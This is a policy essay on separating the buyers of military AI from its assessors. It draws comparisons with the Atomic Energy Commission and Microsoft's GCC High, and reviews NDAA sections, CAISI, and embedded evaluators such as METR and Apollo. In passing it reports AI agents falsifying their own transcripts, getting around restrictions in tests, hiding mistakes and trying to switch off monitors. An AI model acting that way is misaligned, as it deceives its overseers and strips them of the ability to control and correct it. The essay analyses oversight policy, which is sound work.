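The two cases involve different mechanisms. If agencies could have easily replaced Microsoft's cloud, FedRAMP could have refused GCC High and sent its users to Amazon or Google. Being able to switch easily between reactor companies would have helped the AEC much less, because its officials wanted the whole nuclear industry to succeed. That desire was already influencing them in 1955, before the country had any commercial reactors to depend on.

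If Congress had given reactor safety to a separate agency from the beginning, that would have helped with the AEC's problem. But FedRAMP was already separate from the Justice Department and did not need GCC High itself, and it still gave way.

The National Security Agency both evaluates and uses AI models, a double role that looks more like the AEC's. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil could come to resemble GCC High if millions of people build one company's model into their daily work before anyone has finished testing it.

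### Where the comparisons fail

Unlike an AI agent, email software does not act on its own. Storm-0558 was an outside attacker, and almost immediately after Microsoft canceled the stolen key, the group went back to phishing for passwords. When an AI agent misbehaves because of its training, there is no key to cancel. The misbehavior is also harder to detect, because the agent itself may hide it. The hackers could try to evade the State Department's rule, but the email program did not help them, whereas OpenAI's agents falsified some of their own transcripts in July 2026.

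Reactors also had an established engineering science by the time of the cooling hearings. The two sides could argue about a specific temperature limit and agree on the kinds of experiment that would help settle it. Nobody has a comparable limit for how deceptive an AI model may be, or a reliable way to measure deceptiveness.

But this difference was smaller in the 1950s. According to Walker and Wellock, the AEC did not know how well steel would hold up under stress inside a reactor, and it had to judge each design separately. In 1956 the chairman of its expert panel told Congress that deciding whether the danger was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment". AI testing today is probably closer to that stage than to 1973. However, the AEC could legally stop a company from operating a reactor, while American AI developers submit their models for testing voluntarily.

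Competition weakens the Microsoft comparison. Microsoft supplied agencies with their operating system, email, office programs and much of their security software, and no rival could replace all of that quickly. The Pentagon has several suppliers of frontier AI and was willing to exclude one of them. In 2025 the government also arranged for agencies to use ChatGPT for $1, Google's Gemini for 47 cents and xAI's Grok for 42 cents. ProPublica compared these deals with Microsoft's free upgrades and advised agencies to be wary. An agency is less likely to become tied to one company when three offer their products for almost nothing, though it could still come to depend on having one or another of them.

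Competition helps most when at least one supplier is doing better than the others. The review board could point to security controls that Microsoft's rivals already used. After the incidents of summer 2026, the Pentagon had no such obvious example to show its AI suppliers.

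## Proposals for separating the buyer from the assessor

In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission so that the officials who promoted reactors no longer judged their safety. In December 2025 Congress did nearly the opposite for military AI by putting the head of CDAO, the Pentagon's main AI buyer, in charge of a new team that will decide how the department assesses its models.

Some other remedies would also leave the buyer in charge but give it better information or more suppliers to choose from. The rest would bring in a civilian agency or private evaluators.

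### Contract terms

An agency can ask for better access in a contract without waiting for Congress. For example, a clause giving the agency a model's weights would allow the deeper tests that retired general Jack Shanahan had in mind.

Developers have a good reason to resist giving outsiders access to their models, because anyone who steals the weights gets the whole product. But OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to let outside assessors use source code, training data and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The assessors work on OpenAI's premises, which reduces the risk of theft. The Pentagon could ask for the same access for its own testers.

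An incident-reporting clause would require a supplier to tell the Pentagon whenever one of its agents got around a restriction, even in private tests. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, claiming that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI calls the lawsuit unfair. If the alleged figure is even roughly right, customers who relied on public disclosures missed most of the incidents.

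The clause would also have to cover contractors, since Palantir's or Amazon's logs may hold the best evidence of what an agent did. The definition of a "covered contract" in S. 4656, a Senate bill on the Pentagon's AI contracts, is broad enough to do this, because it includes hosting, integrating and evaluating a model as well as supplying one.

After Anthropic's exclusion, vendors may also want protection before they admit faults. A contract could promise that the agency won't exclude a supplier for reporting a fault in good faith, while leaving the agency free to stop using the faulty model. It is unclear whether any pending bill would do this. The promise would need limits, or a vendor could hide a serious fault in a long list of trivial ones and claim protection for all of them. It also couldn't protect the vendor from its other customers or a state attorney general.

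These clauses would reduce the vendor's knowledge advantage and some of its fear of speaking up, but they would do little about adoption targets. The office that bought the model would probably still receive the reports and decide whether to enforce the contract, and enforcing it might mean losing a popular tool.

### Several suppliers

President Trump's Memorandum 11 told agencies to bring in models from several vendors. The House and Senate drafts of the next defense authorization act also include measures to promote competition in AI procurement, according to *The NDAA*, an Institute for Law & AI commentary (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026).

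Being able to switch suppliers gives an agency less reason to ignore a bad test result, but only if it has prepared to switch. A second contract won't help much in an emergency if the agency has connected its databases to only one model and trained its staff only on that one.

Having several suppliers also helps much less if their models share a weakness. Suppose each of three models has a 10 percent chance of a serious hidden fault. If the faults are independent, the chance that all three have one is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If the fault comes from a training method that all three developers use, the chance could be close to 10 percent, a hundred times higher.

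The real figure is probably somewhere in between, but there is some evidence of shared weaknesses. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents. The Pentagon also can't look far beyond these companies for a different kind of model. Congress barred the department from using AI from DeepSeek or from companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. There are good security reasons for the ban, and it allows waivers for research and evaluation.

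Somebody has to compare the suppliers to find a weakness they share. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which the nonprofit assessed the risk from misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. The Pentagon could commission a similar exercise on the versions it uses, and would learn more from it than from four separate acceptance tests that each used a different method.

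### What Congress has required

The team led by CDAO comes from section 1533 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the annual act in which Congress sets defense policy. ARI, an advocacy group that lobbied on the act, welcomed the section in *five ai policy wins in the ndaa* because it said oversight of military AI "can't be ad hoc".

The team must write a standard framework for assessing models, with testing procedures, performance standards and requirements for documenting a model's development. It must also match the level of assessment to the risk of each use. But its stated purpose includes enabling the "rapid development or procurement" of models, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025). The listed members include technology, AI and acquisition officials from across the department, but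 not the director of operational test and evaluation. The secretary can add other offices.

Section 1535 created an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, led by the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must develop policy for systems more advanced than today's. Its duties include assessing "the capability for humans to override artificial intelligence", according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). This duty comes closer to addressing loss of control than anything in section 1533.

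| Deadline | What the Pentagon must do |
| --- | --- |
| April 1, 2026 | Set up the steering committee |
| June 1, 2026 | Set up the assessment team |
| January 1, 2027 | Choose offices to lead on AI in particular fields |
| January 31, 2027 | Send Congress the committee's report and publish the unclassified part |
| June 1, 2027 | Finish the assessment framework |
| January 1, 2028 | Finish assessing its major AI systems |

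It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the first two deadlines. As of June 30, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that the steering committee existed, and none seems to have appeared since. The act didn't require a public announcement, so the committee may well be meeting. Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth in March for a briefing on it.

The later dates are more worrying. Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of their release, so the department could go through several models before the framework's deadline for assessing the first. The definition of a major system also leaves out any system with fewer than 500 users a year. A model as capable as Mythos would fall outside it if only a 40-person cyber team used it. Basumallik and colleagues also say that some of the most powerful systems might have very few users.

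They also warn that the steering committee has no staff or budget and might meet only three or four times before its report is due. Its members run the armed services and the offices that buy and spread AI, so it can't provide much independence. The public report may still be useful because it would give outsiders a rare look at how senior officials think about overriding an AI system.

Congress has also made the intelligence agencies responsible for judging AI products they use. Lawfare reports that the agencies must set testing standards for common uses of AI, and that each agency must track the safety and effectiveness of the systems it buys.

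The bill for fiscal year 2027 could improve on this. A draft from the House Armed Services Committee has sections on an AI incident and vulnerability reporting program for the department and on a "Rapid Deployment Framework" for models. If the program covers only incidents inside the department, it would miss an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which happened during a supplier's own test. In July the House and Senate were still working from separate drafts, and it is unclear which provisions will survive.

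### A civilian tester with legal duties

CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements and has stopped publishing its findings. Congress could require developers to submit their models, give the center a secure budget and tell it to publish at least a summary of each result. The center would then have less reason to fear losing access over a critical report.

OpenAI supports federal testing, possibly through CAISI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The company also told California's governor in October that it backed mandatory annual audits by independent firms. OpenAI may want the scrutiny after the events of the summer, and it may also prefer a single federal test to different rules in every state. Either motive is compatible with a good law, but Congress would need to watch how much the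 companies shape the tests.

A state audit law would apply to suppliers without the Pentagon's help, and a company couldn't simply withdraw from it. But annual audits would lag behind new releases, so they are better suited to assessing a company's general practices than a particular model.

The main objection to CAISI is that it lacks the classified information and skills needed to judge military systems. This objection is strong for measuring hacking skill, which is the NSA's job, but weaker for loss of control, because a tester doesn't need classified information to check whether a model hides its mistakes or tries to switch off a monitor. Experts from other agencies can already join CAISI's evaluations, and Britain's institute has recruited from the country's signals intelligence agency.

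Money may be the bigger obstacle. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluating AI, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Each company would spend about $200 million a year, or 20 times CAISI's annual budget.

The Pentagon would also have to act on CAISI's results. Under section 1533, the new framework must let the department use other agencies' assessments to meet its own requirements. This could avoid a lot of duplicated work, but an office in a hurry might rely on a good result for a commercial model and skip testing the government version it was about to deploy. The section also doesn't require the Pentagon to stop using a model if another agency finds something alarming.

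### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier AI developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the developer kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Anthropic unilaterally committed to providing this access, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

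Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has, whereas a bank can't send its supervisors away. Gyges also points out that METR is small and has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies.

On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of oversight:

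- controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of its board.

The accord's controls should ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The accord therefore covers misbehavior that the NSA's cyber benchmark doesn't appear to measure. But it is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it establishes no government-appointed auditor or common testing method. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) explains that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, so the accord may still have some legal effect.

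CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on December 3 the companies agreed to hire their external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. They met with the administration's AI task force, which is led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* So the official who follows up on the accord also oversees agencies that use the companies' products.

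#### What the evaluators can see and publish

Anthropic and OpenAI had already begun letting evaluators in. The main arrangements, as the companies and evaluators describe them, are below.

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with employee-like access |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The section on chemical and biological weapons in a company risk report | Narrow access; needs approval to publish |
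| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against oversight | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest training run based on trial and reward | Sets its own priorities within agreed access |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar faults | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers |

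METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest of these. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly challenge them. METR can't access customer data or the design of the models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

Critics say OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

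Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an agreement under which Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that. The paper treats the right to explain such limits as an essential part of the agreement.

Employees may also hesitate to tell outside evaluators about problems. In October OpenAI fired three safety staff, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, which appears to be a repost of a CNBC report. Two of them said they believed they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. The firings might well discourage other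 employees from speaking to evaluators, whichever account is right.

#### Who pays and who chooses

AI developers choose their own evaluators. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic also pays Accenture to evaluate it, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement and says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess. An evaluator that holds no shares can still feel pressure if it hopes for another contract.

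Accenture has a further conflict of interest because it helps businesses and governments deploy AI. If it found Claude unsafe to deploy, it could lose some of that work as well as a client.

A pooled fund could solve part of this problem. Each developer would pay in, and a separate body would assign evaluators, so no developer could reward a lenient evaluator. But if payments were voluntary, the fund could collapse if two or three large developers left.

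Embedded evaluators could tell the Pentagon how a model was trained, which a buyer usually doesn't know, and warn it about a fault before the next version arrived. But they work in the companies' offices and can't see what an agent does on a classified network. It is also unclear whether they will examine government-specific models such as Claude Gov. The Pentagon would still have to monitor the model in use, and its adoption targets would still give it a reason to move quickly.

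### The case for keeping assessment close to the mission

An outside assessor may not understand the job. Suppose a model summarizes intercepted messages and leaves out those it considers unreliable. An experienced analyst could judge whether leaving them out was good practice or dangerous, but a tester at the Commerce Department probably couldn't. Congress seems to have accepted this argument. When Hegseth chooses offices to lead on AI in particular fields, section 1533 requires him to consider their expertise and their "equities in the functional area", meaning their stake in the work.

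Outside assessment can also take too long. Apollo's study at OpenAI will last four months, so a department that waited for a similar study after each release would miss Hegseth's 30-day target by about three months. The delay could even make people less safe if, for example, the new version fixed a security flaw in the old one. Assessors can reduce the delay by starting before a model's release. Findings about how a company trains its models may also apply to its next model, so assessors wouldn't have to start over each time.

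Finally, an assessor may find a problem and be unable to act on it. There is no public sign that the British institute's findings have stopped a release. FedRAMP approved Microsoft's GCC High despite its reviewers' doubts because agencies were already using it. Separation works better when the outside office has legal power, as the Commerce Department had when it restricted Anthropic's models in June. But officials with a veto may use it too freely if they never have to do the work the model was meant to help with.

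As a milder alternative to a veto, Congress could require officials to notify it within 30 days, and explain why, whenever they deploy a model despite a bad assessment. Section 1061 of the 2026 act already requires a similar notice when the Pentagon waives its rules on autonomous weapons. Officials could still deploy the model in an emergency, but they would have to sign a statement of their reasons, which others could check if the model later misbehaved.
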